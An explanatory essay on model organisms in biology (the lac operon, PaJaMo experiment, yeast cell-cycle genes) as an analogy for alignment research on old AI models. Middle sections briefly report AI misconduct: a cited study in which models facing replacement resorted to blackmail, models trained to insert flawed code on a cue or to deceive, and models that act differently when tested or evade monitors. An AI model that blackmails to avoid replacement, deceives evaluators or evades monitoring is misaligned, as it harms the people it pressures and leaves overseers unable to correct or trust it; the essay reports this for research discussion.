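# Simple model organisms in biology as an analogy for alignment research on old AI models

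## What a model organism is, and what the comparison with old AI models claims

A model organism is a species that biologists study in depth partly to learn about other species. Among the best known are the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, baker's yeast, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and biologists first worked out much of what they know about human cells in one of these four. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, argue that studying old or small AI models can similarly help them understand the models that replace them. If they are right, a careful study of a language model from 2020 remains useful after the model is obsolete; otherwise, much of the field's published work goes out of date about as fast as the models it examined.

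### Scope, target and the history of the term

In *Model Organisms*, the philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) describe laboratory species by their representational scope and representational target. The scope is the range of other organisms researchers expect the results to hold for, and the target is the set of phenomena they use the species to study. Red-eared terrapins, in which biologists study how turtle shells develop, have a narrow scope (turtles) and a narrow target (the shell). At the other extreme, biologists use fruit flies to study inheritance, development and physiology, and they extend the results to animals that look nothing like flies. *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* gives the example of research on diabetes in flies. Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term "model organism" for species with both a wide scope and a wide target, so a dog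 can be very useful for research on behaviour or disease without being one.

Used alone, "target" means the species or AI system that researchers hope to learn about. Extrapolation is inferring that a finding from the system they studied also holds in the target. Ankeny and Leonelli insist that each such inference from one species to many needs its own evidence.

The use of model organisms is older than the term. Geneticists were already working with flies, rats and mice early in the twentieth century, mostly to study basic biological processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the fly became a model for other species only with the rise of molecular biology from the 1950s. The term "model organism" spread in the 1990s with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. A 1990 US government report on the project featured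 a small set of other species, including *E. coli*, yeast, the fruit fly, the roundworm and the mouse.

In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, made model organisms an official category by listing eight: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, roundworm, a social amoeba and budding yeast. It added the plant thale cress the next year, and by 2007 the chicken, a filamentous fungus, the water flea and fission yeast. In January 2009, NIH's list, *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research*, still included no bacteria, not even *E. coli*. Biologists call *E. coli* a model organism anyway, which suggests that most of them use the term loosely.

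### Why a bacterium can be informative about people

Common descent is the reason to expect any of this to work. Genes are homologous if they descend from the same ancestral gene. In 1970 the biologist Walter Fitch divided homologous genes into orthologs and paralogs, as *Quest for Orthologs in the era of Data Deluge and AI* (2025) recounts. Orthologs began to diverge when one species split into two, so a human gene and its yeast ortholog are roughly the same gene after a very long separation. Paralogs began to diverge when a genome acquired a second copy of a gene. If different species have also kept the process that the genes carry out, biologists call it a conserved mechanism. Resemblance alone does not establish homology, since bats and insects both have wings but their last common ancestor had none.

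Mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors in DNA, is a clear example of a conserved mechanism. The copying enzyme gets about one base in ten million wrong, and repair lowers the error rate by a factor of 1,000, according to figures in MIT News. *Mechanisms in E. coli and Human Mismatch Repair*, the biochemist Paul Modrich's Nobel lecture (2015), describes the steps in *E. coli*. A protein called MutS binds to the mismatched pair of bases. Another protein, MutL, joins it, and together they activate MutH, which cuts one of the two DNA strands. MutH must cut the new strand, because that is the one with the mistake. The new strand is identifiable because enzymes attach chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA only some time after copying, which leaves the new strand briefly untagged. After MutH cuts the untagged strand, other enzymes remove the stretch that contains the error, and the copying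 machinery fills the gap. Bacteria in which any one of the four main genes is broken mutate 50 to 100 times as often.

In 1993 cancer researchers reported that certain human tumours had an unusual number of mutations in short repetitive stretches of DNA. Some of these tumours came from patients with Lynch syndrome, a hereditary condition that causes about 5% of colon cancers. Modrich and colleagues knew the pattern from *E. coli* with defective mismatch repair, so they tested tumour cells for the same defect and found it. Some cell lines lacked a working pair of proteins, MSH2 and MSH6, which are homologs of the bacterial protein MutS, and others lacked a pair of MutL homologs. Defects in one pair or the other cause most Lynch syndrome cancers. Simple organisms remained useful after that discovery. *The Mutator Phenotype* describes experiments in which researchers copied the patients' mutations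 into yeast genes and saw mutation rates rise.

Part of the bacterial mechanism did not carry over to humans. Modrich warned that the human mechanism "differs in fundamental ways". Biochemists can rebuild a minimal version of it from eight proteins, none of which is a homolog of MutH. Someone who had extrapolated the whole bacterial pathway to humans in 1990 would have correctly predicted how the cell finds the error, but not how it picks the strand. Common descent makes an extrapolation plausible in advance, as *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* argues, but it does not establish which parts of a mechanism have survived.

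### Language models and how developers replace them

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. A chatbot is a language model with an interface and some other software around it. The model is a neural network, which is made of a very large number of simple computing units arranged in layers. Rather than programmers writing rules for the predictions, training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, known as weights. The layout of layers and connections is the network's architecture. Most language models use the transformer architecture, introduced in 2017. Its distinctive components, attention heads, move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one.

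Developers build a model in a sequence of steps called the training pipeline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main stages of training, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network on a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer, or on whether mathematics or code is correct.

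Alignment researchers study how to make AI models behave as people intend. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work leans towards behaviour. Researchers check whether models deceive users or cheat on tasks, and try training methods that might prevent it. Some do interpretability research, trying to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

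Developers replace language models quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of language systems at the end of 2025, and within a year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released successors. Competition drives some of that pace, and so does a change in how developers improve models. They used to gain mostly by making models larger and pretraining them on more data. By 2025 they gained increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and a developer can redo post-training on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. So a new model may differ from the old one mainly in post-training, the stage that shapes behavior and that alignment researchers care about most. A study that takes a year can easily appear after its subject has become an old model, one that its developer has replaced.

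### The argument in premises

The argument from model organisms has four steps, each open to a different kind of evidence.

1. Research on simple organisms revealed mechanisms that complex organisms share. The histories of *E. coli*, yeast, *Drosophila* and *C. elegans* test this, provided that the failures count along with the successes.
2. Those findings carried over because the species are related. A comparison of what did and did not carry over from the four organisms tests this.
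3. Old AI models are simpler relatives of new ones. Interpretability researchers test this when they look for the same attention heads in one model after another, and developers test it, without meaning to, whenever they replace an architecture or a training method.
4. So findings on old models should keep their value for new ones. The direct test is to repeat an old finding on a newer model. Where researchers trained the behaviour into the old model themselves, they also need to know whether it resembles the same behaviour when nobody put it there.

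Mismatch repair supports the claim about simple organisms in the modest sense that some mechanisms are shared, but the conclusion requires more than that. Textbooks are full of bacterial and fly discoveries that turned out to hold in humans because those are the ones worth including. A researcher with a new result on an old model therefore can't tell from these examples whether it will carry over to newer models, as MutS did from bacteria to humans, or fail to, as MutH did.

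The riskiest part of the analogy is the claim that AI models are relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which scientists use neural networks as stand-ins for animals and people. It is unclear how far findings from these networks apply to animals and people, because a network shares no evolutionary history with a brain. In 2021, the philosopher Hardalupas proposed classing such networks with "Krogh organisms", species that physiologists choose because they make a particular problem easy to study. One example is the squid, whose giant nerve fibre made it easier to study electrical signals.

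Old and new language models are much more similar to each other than a network is to a brain. Developers reuse architectures, code and training text, and sometimes start a new model from the weights of an earlier one, which is roughly the software equivalent of descent. But developers can replace any component of a model, while a lineage of animals cannot replace its genetic code. Two models can also behave alike despite quite different internal workings because they trained on much the same human writing, just as bats and insects both fly but evolved flight separately.

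GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The claim that it is a good model organism is too vague to be true or false until someone answers Ankeny and Leonelli's two questions by specifying which other models it is meant to represent and which phenomena it is used to study. A result about how a transformer repeats a phrase from earlier in the text might hold very widely, while one about how a chatbot responds to the news that its developer will shut it down could depend on one company's post-training in a particular year.

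### Two things that AI researchers call a model organism

"Model organism" has two uses in AI. Sometimes it means an ordinarily trained model that many people study, such as GPT-2 or Google's Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. This use is closer to the biologist's yeast or fly. More often, in safety papers, it means a language model that researchers have trained to show a behaviour they want to study, such as writing flawed code whenever a certain cue appears in the prompt. "Trait model" is a clearer name for this second kind.

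In biology, the counterpart of a trait model is an animal that researchers have altered so that it develops a disease. *The Mutator Phenotype* also mentions mice that are prone to spontaneous cancers because geneticists engineered them to lack working mismatch repair proteins. A drug result from such mice may not carry over to patients, because mice differ from humans and a cancer that follows from an engineered defect may differ from one that arose by itself. Results from a trait model made from an old language model face the same two problems, since the old model may differ from current ones and a trait that researchers produced deliberately may differ from one that arose by itself.

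In 2009 the biologist Jessica Bolker distinguished exemplars, which are typical members of a larger group, from surrogates, which substitute for one specific target. A surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, but it need not be typical of anything. Ankeny and Leonelli rightly object that flies and yeast often serve as both, but the distinction fits AI rather well. Someone who studies Gemma to learn how transformers work wants an exemplar, while someone who trains a model to deceive in order to test ways of removing the deception wants a surrogate. If that deception is easier to remove than real deception would be, the model is a poor surrogate, even if the base model was typical.

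### Whether safety research needs frontier models

People who build AI and people who worry about it also disagree about how far old models can serve alignment research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that a major reason it exists is its belief that safety research has to be done on frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

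Both companies sell frontier models, so their conclusion is convenient for them, but the reasons for it are good. Some behaviours depend on ability. A model that cannot work out when it is being tested cannot change its behaviour in response, so researchers who look for such changes in a weak model will find nothing and may be falsely reassured. Some safety methods also depend on ability. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained o1, then a frontier model, to reason through written safety rules before it answers, a method that is of little use to a model that reasons badly. Researchers who test a monitoring scheme on a model too weak to evade it also learn very little about the scheme.

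On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in a 2023 essay for *Time* that progress in capabilities was far ahead of progress in alignment, and even of progress in understanding what goes on inside the models. If that is so, researchers have plenty left to do on the models they already have. Some of this work requires no trained model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, consists of definitions and proofs about when a system can score well on a stated goal while failing at the intended one. Other work needs only small models. In 2024, Casper and colleagues demonstrated a defence against unforeseen failures on models such as Llama-2-7B-chat, which was by then well behind the frontier. Anyone with modest funds can download a model of that size, look inside it and rerun the experiment, whereas outsiders can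 do much less with a frontier model kept on its developer's servers. People who hold this view add that each more capable model brings new dangers before researchers have dealt with the old ones.

If safety research needs ever stronger models, a pause in building them would stall the research. Otherwise, a pause would give researchers time to catch up.

The camps are partly answering different questions, because a stronger model can improve a study without being necessary to it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models the role of an office assistant that learns that it is due to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, a frontier model at the time, often resorted to blackmail, and the less capable DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of trials. The researchers could have discovered the behaviour without frontier models, but they needed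 them to show that it affected the best products of the day. Whether a study needs a frontier model also depends on its subject. Theory doesn't, and much interpretability work can start on small models, but measuring what the newest model can do requires that model.

Even the strictest advocates of frontier research have to extrapolate, because no model stays at the frontier for long. Claude Opus 4 and o1 are both old models now, so a developer who relies today on what Lynch or Guan and their colleagues found is assuming that the finding still holds for newer models.

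## E. coli: a shared genetic code and a different logic of gene control

Biologists expected to learn about animals from bacteria long before anyone could compare the genes of the two. In 1926 the Dutch microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver put it this way: "From the elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same!" (Butyric acid bacteria live by fermenting sugar without oxygen.) His evidence came from metabolism. He and Hendrick Donker argued that the many ways cells break down food are all based on one kind of reaction, the transfer of hydrogen from one molecule to another.

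Support for this view grew over the next three decades. Biochemists found that bacteria need many of the same nutrients as animals. They discovered methionine, an amino acid that people must get from food, as a nutrient that diphtheria bacteria need to grow. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary traits in a bacterium, and in 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase supported this with experiments on a virus that infects *E. coli*.

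In 1954, the French biologist Jacques Monod remarked that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. He had good evidence for a common chemistry and some for a common genetic material, but almost none that the remark held for his own subject, how cells turn genes on and off. Struhl (2026), in *The Semantics and Mechanisms of Enhancers and Promoters*, calls the remark a radical conjecture, because biologists then knew virtually nothing about gene control in eukaryotes, the organisms, from yeast to elephants, whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus.

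Monod apparently never published the remark. He made it after a lecture, and people quote it in different forms. In the strict form, anything true of *E. coli* "must also be true of elephants". Struhl's form ends with "only more so", and he complains that many people leave those words out. A single counterexample refutes the strict form, but it is much less clear what would refute Struhl's.

### How *E. coli* controls its lactose genes

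Monod's work on gene control began in 1940, when he grew *E. coli* on pairs of sugars and saw that, with some pairs, growth came in two bursts with a complete stop in between. The bacteria used up one sugar, then paused while they made the enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) for the other. Lactose, the sugar in milk, became the standard case. *E. coli* splits lactose with the enzyme beta-galactosidase, and makes only traces of it until lactose or certain similar compounds are present. Production then rises more than a thousandfold, and drops straight back when the compound is gone.

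Many biochemists supposed that the sugar reshaped a half-finished protein into the working enzyme. Monod (1965), in *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, describes two findings that ruled this out. He and his colleagues used radioactive labels to show that the cells build the enzyme from scratch. They also tested many compounds similar to lactose. Some that the enzyme could not break down strongly triggered its production, and others that it broke down well did not trigger production at all. The trigger therefore had to act on something other than the enzyme.

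That something is a protein called the repressor. As biologists now understand the system, it works as follows.

1. A regulator gene, called *i*, carries the instructions for the repressor, which the cell makes all the time in small amounts.
2. The repressor binds to the operator, a short stretch of DNA next to three genes. One of the three carries the instructions for beta-galactosidase and another for a protein that brings lactose into the cell. The third is for an enzyme whose purpose Monod did not know.
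3. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. The enzyme that does the copying, RNA polymerase, attaches to the DNA at a site called the promoter. While the repressor sits on the operator, the polymerase cannot copy the three genes, so they are off.
4. When lactose is available, the cell converts a little of it into allolactose. This is the natural inducer: it binds to the repressor and changes the repressor's shape, so that the repressor comes off the operator.
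5. The polymerase then copies all three genes into a single RNA molecule, and the cell makes all three proteins from it. When the lactose runs out, the repressor binds to the operator again.

Monod and François Jacob called a group of neighbouring genes controlled by one operator an operon. They worked out most of this from mutants, years before anyone had isolated a repressor. Jacob (1965), in *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, explained the reasoning with the analogy of a house with two doors. Each door has a radio receiver, and two transmitters broadcast the same signal, which keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, both doors stay shut because the other is still broadcasting. If a receiver breaks, only its own door opens.

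The repressor gene is the transmitter and the operator is the receiver. Jacob and his colleagues built bacteria with two copies of the lactose region, like the house with two doors, and collected mutants that made the enzymes even without an inducer. The mutants fell into the two groups that the scheme predicted. Later, researchers deleted the DNA between some lactose genes and a different operon, one for making purines, which are components of DNA. The remaining lactose genes no longer responded to their usual inducers, but adding purines made them less active.

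### The PaJaMo experiment

The experiment that pointed to a repressor is named after Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod, who carried it out at the Pasteur Institute in Paris between 1957 and 1959. It relied on bacterial mating, in which a "male" bacterium slowly passes its chromosome into a "female", always starting from the same point in a given strain. Jacob and Élie Wollman had worked out when each gene enters the female by separating mating pairs in a kitchen blender at different times. Researchers could therefore put a chosen gene into a whole population of cells at a known time and watch what happened.

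The gene *z* encodes beta-galactosidase, and the gene *i* regulates its production. A plus sign marks a working copy of a gene and a minus sign a defective one. Bacteria with a defective *i* gene make the enzyme constantly. Monod had supposed that these mutants made their own inducer. The other possibility was that normal bacteria made a substance that blocked production, and the mutants lacked it. Putting both versions of *i* into one cell would test this, because production would continue if the mutants made an inducer and stop if normal bacteria made a blocking substance.

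In the main cross, males with working copies of both genes (*z*+ *i*+) mated with females that had neither (*z*– *i*–), with no inducer present. Neither parent could make much enzyme alone, because the males' *z*+ gene was off and the females' copy was defective. The males were sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and to a virus called T6, and the females were resistant to both, so the researchers measured only enzyme made in the females, according to Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment*. Production started almost as soon as the *z*+ gene arrived, and at the full rate. After a while it stopped, unless the researchers added an inducer.

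They also did the reverse cross, with *z*– *i*– males and *z*+ *i*+ females, and these cells made no enzyme without an inducer. Yet both crosses produce cells with the same genes, one working and one defective copy of each. As Buc (2015) points out in *A faith in the coherence of the living world*, the crosses differed only in what the females already contained. Their cytoplasm, the material that fills the cell, held the blocking substance in the reverse cross but not in the main one. In the main cross, the new *z*+ gene could therefore work until the new *i*+ gene had produced enough of the substance to shut it off.

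So the inducer works by inhibiting an inhibitor. Monod credited the physicist Leo Szilard with proposing this at a seminar in Paris, just as the first results were coming in. He also admitted that he should have taken the idea seriously sooner. Years earlier he had found that the amino acid tryptophan shuts down production of the enzyme that makes it, so he already knew that cells could control enzymes by blocking their production.

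The immediate start was surprising for a different reason. Most biologists thought that each gene made its own stable ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins, and that these ribosomes served as templates for one protein. A newly arrived gene should therefore start slowly, as its ribosomes accumulate. Monica Riley, in Pardee's laboratory, tested the same idea by destroying the transferred genes. She loaded them with radioactive phosphorus, which destroys DNA as it decays. Once the gene was gone, the cell could no longer make the enzyme, which meant that the gene had left no lasting template.

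Jacob and Monod proposed that the gene produces a short-lived RNA copy, which they called the messenger, and that ribosomes can read any messenger. The timing supported this only indirectly. In June 1960, Jacob and Sydney Brenner, working with Matthew Meselson in California, found better evidence in *E. coli* infected with a virus. New viral RNA attached to ribosomes that the bacteria had built before the infection, and those ribosomes then made viral proteins. François Gros, working with James Watson's group at Harvard, soon also found messenger RNA in healthy bacteria.

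### What carried over

Every eukaryote that biologists have examined uses messenger RNA, as *E. coli* does. With small exceptions, they also share its genetic code, the set of rules by which a cell translates RNA into protein. RNA has four kinds of base, and a cell reads them in groups of three, called codons. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, more than enough for the 20 standard amino acids and a few stop signals. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA made only of the base U to the contents of broken *E. coli* cells. They got a chain of only the amino acid phenylalanine, so UUU had to stand for phenylalanine.

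Biologists had the whole genetic code table by 1966. In 1967 Nirenberg's group tested whether it applied to animals by comparing *E. coli* with a frog and a guinea pig, and found essentially the same code. In 1978 scientists in California confirmed this in practice by building artificial genes for human insulin, which *E. coli* used to make the protein.

Biologists found the first exception in human mitochondria in 1979. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, have a little DNA of their own, and they read UGA, normally a stop signal, as the amino acid tryptophan. Biologists have since found other exceptions. Some single-celled ciliates read two of the usual stop signals as glutamine, and some yeasts read CUG as serine instead of leucine.

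Francis Crick explained in 1968 why such exceptions are rare. If a codon changes its meaning, almost every protein in the organism changes at once, which is usually fatal. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so a change there does much less damage. The code of *E. coli* is therefore an excellent guide to an elephant's nuclear genes but slightly wrong for its mitochondrial genes.

Allostery was another idea that held widely. In allostery, a molecule switches a protein on or off by binding to it away from the site where the protein does its work. The lactose repressor is an example, since the inducer and the DNA bind to different parts of it. Monod's group came to the general idea partly through two *E. coli* enzymes with different jobs, aspartate transcarbamylase and threonine deaminase. The activity of both enzymes rose along an S-shaped curve as the concentration of their raw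 material increased, much as haemoglobin takes up oxygen.

In 1965 Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux explained the curve with a model. The protein consists of *n* identical units that flip together between two shapes. In the simplest version, the raw material binds to only one of the shapes, and the fraction of sites it fills is

Y = α(1 + α)ⁿ⁻¹ / (L + (1 + α)ⁿ)

Here α is the concentration of the raw material, measured relative to how tightly it binds. L is the ratio of the amount of protein in the non-binding shape to the amount in the binding shape when nothing is attached. A large L makes the curve S-shaped. If L is zero, the formula reduces to α/(1 + α) and the S disappears. An inhibitor can bind away from the working site and raise L by favouring the non-binding shape. An activator can lower L, also without touching the working site.

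Allostery is a weaker example of extrapolation from *E. coli* than it looks, though, because biologists arrived at the general principle by comparing bacteria with mammals, and much of the evidence came from the mammals. By Monod's own account, the first known allosteric enzyme came from rabbit muscle. According to Buc, the first good evidence that an allosteric protein changes shape came from haemoglobin, in which Max Perutz found that two marked points moved about 20% closer together when oxygen bound.

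The discovery that proteins control genes by binding to DNA can more fairly be credited to research on bacteria. Jacob and Monod at first suspected that the repressor was RNA. By 1967 other researchers had shown that repressors are proteins that bind to particular DNA sequences. Human cells have roughly 1,600 kinds of protein that control genes in this way.

### What did not carry over

In most eukaryotes, nearly every gene has its own promoter and messenger RNA, even when several genes work on the same task, so the operon is not the usual unit of control. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a partial exception, with about 15% of its genes in operons. But these probably evolved separately from bacterial ones, and the worm's cells cut the long RNA into single-gene messengers before using it.

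Jacob and Monod also believed that cells control genes only by repression, but this proved false even in *E. coli*. In 1965, Ellis Englesberg and his colleagues reported that a protein turns on the genes the bacterium needs to use another sugar, arabinose. Struhl describes Jacob and Monod as "rather dogmatic" on the point. Buc says that every system they had analysed happened to work by repression, and that biologists mistook this coincidence for a rule for too long. Even the lactose operon needs an activator protein to reach its full rate. The rule had therefore failed to carry over from one set of *E. coli* genes to another before anyone could test it in animals.

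Another surprise was that a gene can be split into separate stretches of DNA. In 1964 Charles Yanofsky and colleagues had shown that the order of mutations along an *E. coli* gene matches the order of the altered amino acids in its protein, and it was natural to think of any gene as one continuous stretch. In 1977 the groups of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that messenger RNA from a virus that infects human cells matched several separate stretches of DNA. When they paired the RNA with the DNA, the DNA between those stretches formed loops visible under an electron microscope.

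These intervening stretches are called introns. The cell copies them into RNA along with the rest of the gene, then cuts them out and joins up the remainder. Most human genes have several, and they are often far longer than the parts that specify the protein. *E. coli* has almost none, so thirty years of work on its genes had given biologists no reason to look for them. The bacterium also cannot remove human introns, so anyone who wants it to make a human protein must give it a version of the gene without them.

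DNA replication is perhaps the oddest failure, because copying DNA is one of a cell's most basic tasks. *E. coli* and human cells both unwind the two strands, use each as a template and start each new piece with a short stretch of RNA. But the main *E. coli* proteins that carry out these steps are not orthologs of the human proteins that do the same jobs. In 1999 Detlef Leipe, L. Aravind and Eugene Koonin suggested that much of this machinery had evolved twice.

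*E. coli* and animals also control DNA replication differently. In his Nobel lecture, Jacob proposed that replication starts when a substance in the cell acts on a particular DNA sequence, and in *E. coli* it does. Struhl notes that in animals, the group of proteins that starts replication has no built-in preference for any sequence and binds at different places in different cell types.

### On by default or off by default

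The deepest difference is in what happens to a gene when no regulator acts on it. *Fundamentally Different Logic of Gene Regulation in Eukaryotes and Prokaryotes* (Struhl, 1999) describes this difference. Prokaryotes are organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria. In *E. coli*, a promoter with no regulatory sequences around it works about as well in the living cell as it does on purified DNA in a test tube, because nothing stops the polymerase from reaching it. Turning off a gene with a strong promoter therefore requires a repressor. Activators are useful only for genes whose promoters are weak or already blocked.

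In eukaryotes, a strong promoter works well on purified DNA but hardly at all in the cell, because the cell keeps its DNA wound around proteins called histones, in a packed form called chromatin. At many promoters, the first component of the copying machinery to attach can't bind to wound DNA, and without it the rest doesn't attach either. Many activators can still bind to wound DNA, and they bring in other proteins that loosen or chemically alter the chromatin near the gene. So practically every eukaryotic gene needs activators, while repressors are optional.

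This arrangement allows kinds of control that Struhl found hard to imagine in bacteria. His example is *HO*, a yeast gene that is active only briefly in each cycle of cell growth and division. While the cell is dividing, an activator called Swi5 binds near the gene and brings in a group of proteins that reshape the chromatin, and a second group follows. Swi5 then disappears, but the altered chromatin remains as a kind of record, and much later it allows another activator to bind and switch the gene on. *E. coli* regulators act more or less directly on the polymerase, so they leave no such record.

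Twenty-seven years later, Struhl concluded in a 2026 review that Monod had been right. The review still includes his argument about chromatin, so he has not changed his mind about the facts. His verdict differs because he is now asking about gene control at a more general level. The table lists claims that a biologist might draw from *E. coli*, from most general to most specific, alongside what Struhl reports about eukaryotes.

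| Claim based on *E. coli* | In eukaryotes |
|---|---|
| Proteins that bind to particular DNA sequences control genes | Holds |
| There are separate DNA sites for the copying machinery, for repressors and for activators | Holds |
| Activators work by contact with the copying machinery, usually close to the gene | Holds |
| That contact is with RNA polymerase itself | Fails: activators touch other proteins, mainly a large complex called Mediator |
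| RNA polymerase can find a promoter without a set of helper proteins | Fails: the full machinery has more than 50 proteins |
| A gene with a good promoter is on unless something blocks it | Fails: it is off unless something activates it |

For a long time the claim about close contact seemed to fail in animals, because enhancers, the DNA sites where activators bind, can lie very far from the gene they control. Struhl argues that these distant enhancers work by looping the DNA round to a second enhancer near the promoter, and that the last step always acts over a short distance. In one experiment, an enhancer strongly stimulated a promoter 75 bases away, did so weakly at 220 bases and had no effect beyond 500. It worked from 2,300 bases away only when the promoter also had activator sites close to it. Biologists had first demonstrated such loops in *E. coli* in the 1980s, so closer study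 showed that gene control in animals and bacteria is more alike in this respect than it had seemed.

In other respects, closer study has shown bacteria and eukaryotes to be more different than they seemed. *Different gene regulation strategies revealed by analysis of binding motifs* (2009) compared more than 950 of the DNA patterns that regulators bind to. A bacterial regulator can pick out a single site in the whole genome, while eukaryotic regulators bind at many places where they have no effect, and only a cluster of binding sites marks the right place.

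Genome size helps explain this. Counting both strands, a given sequence of 12 bases should occur by chance less than once in the 4.6 million bases of *E. coli*, but around 360 times in the 3 billion of a human. More recently, Chemistry World's *Collective interactions dominate gene regulation in eukaryotes* reported that in human cells the part of a regulator that binds DNA is not the main thing that determines where the regulator goes. If that is right, the bacterial account of how a protein finds its gene does not hold in people, although human proteins still bind DNA and control genes.

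The strict form of Monod's saying is false, as introns alone show. Struhl defends the form with "only more so", and he is right that the general concepts have lasted remarkably well. But almost any difference can be described as "more so". The phrase fairly describes more proteins and longer loops, but not a gene that is off by default instead of on, which is the reverse of the bacterial case. Monod saw the same danger in allostery, a theory that he said could explain so much that it excluded "nothing, or nearly nothing".

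## Yeast: which genes a human copy can replace

Biologists often discovered only by chance that an *E. coli* finding didn't hold in people, as happened with introns. In yeast they can test for differences directly by disabling a gene, inserting its human ortholog and seeing whether the cell survives. Yeast suits this test better than *E. coli* because it is a eukaryote whose last common ancestor with humans lived about a billion years ago. Laurent, Young and colleagues (2015), in *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast*, counted human orthologs for about 2,300 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes.

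Biologists work mainly with two species of yeast. Budding yeast, which bakers and brewers use, grows a small bud that swells into a daughter cell. Fission yeast is a rod-shaped cell that grows longer and then splits across the middle. Their lineages separated more than 400 million years ago.

### How mutants revealed the steps of cell division

Around 1970 the geneticist Leland Hartwell set out to find the genes that budding yeast needs in order to divide. Nobody can grow a mutant that doesn't divide, so according to Rockefeller University's *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm*, Hartwell used temperature-sensitive mutants, in which one protein works at a low temperature but fails at a higher one. Researchers can grow these cells at the low temperature, then warm them and watch what goes wrong.

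Hartwell wanted mutants whose cells all stopped dividing at the same stage. Most temperature-sensitive mutants were no use to him, because a cell that can't make proteins or obtain energy stops at whatever stage it happens to be in. In budding yeast, the size of the bud shows roughly what stage a cell has reached.

In 1970 Hartwell, Culotti and Reid described photographing mutant cells at intervals to learn two things about each gene. The execution point is the time when the cell normally uses the gene. A cell past that point when the temperature rises can finish dividing, but one that has not reached it gets stuck. The termination point is the stage at which those cells get stuck. The first three genes they studied had execution points around the time the bud appears, but different termination points.

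The next year Culotti and Hartwell, in *Genetic control of the cell division cycle in yeast*, added seven genes that the cell needs to divide its nucleus. Mutants in one gene stopped early in the process, those in four stopped midway and those in two stopped late. Hartwell's group eventually found more than 50 such genes. One of them, *CDC28*, acts at a step they called "start", after which the cell is committed to dividing.

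A list of the genes a cell needs to divide doesn't show which ones control when it divides. Paul Nurse, who began a similar search in fission yeast in Edinburgh in 1973, accidentally found a way to identify them. Mutants that can't divide keep growing, so he was looking for unusually long cells when he noticed a colony of unusually small ones. Fission yeast normally divides at a fixed size, so these cells had to be dividing too early.

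Nurse spent most of a year collecting about 50 of these "wee" mutants, and nearly all had a defect in the same gene, *wee1*. Since losing *wee1* makes cells divide early, the gene must normally delay division. *Using genetics to understand biology* (Nurse and Hayles, 2019) describes how he found the one exception. It was on a plate so overgrown with fungus that he threw it away one Friday afternoon, then felt guilty and cycled back that evening to get it out of the bin. This mutant's defect was in *cdc2*, which he already knew was necessary for division.

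Cells with a broken *cdc2* never entered mitosis, the stage at which a cell separates its copied chromosomes, while cells with an overactive *cdc2* entered it too soon. This suggested that the gene helped control when mitosis began, as well as being necessary for it.

Nurse later found that *cdc2* also acts at an earlier point, before the cell copies its DNA. He had been using *cdc2* mutants as a comparison group and expected almost none of them to be able to mate. About 20% did, and he spent months repeating the experiment to get the result he expected before he considered that 20% might be correct.

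In 1982 Nurse and his colleagues put pieces of budding yeast DNA into fission yeast with a defective *cdc2*. One piece, which contained Hartwell's *CDC28*, restored division. Budding yeast also has a gene named *cdc2*, but it is a different gene that encodes part of an enzyme that copies DNA.

### A human gene in a yeast cell

If two such distant yeasts shared this gene, humans might have it too. In 1984 Nurse moved to the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, where some colleagues couldn't see what yeast had to do with cancer, according to Cancer Research UK's *From yeast to sea urchins* (2014). Melanie Lee, who worked in his laboratory, first looked for human genes with sequences similar to *cdc2*. But *cdc2* encodes a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and humans have at least 500 protein kinases. Lee found kinase genes but couldn't tell whether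 any was the right one.

So she searched by function instead, using a complementation test. She used fission yeast whose Cdc2 protein stopped working at higher temperatures. (Cancer Research UK describes yeast that lacked the gene altogether, but Nurse describes a temperature-sensitive mutant in his Nobel lecture.) She put a large collection of human genes into these cells on plasmids, small rings of DNA that yeast can copy. The genes were DNA copies of human messenger RNA, so they contained no introns. At the higher temperature, a cell grows long without dividing unless it carries a human gene that can replace *cdc2*, in which case it divides and forms a colony.

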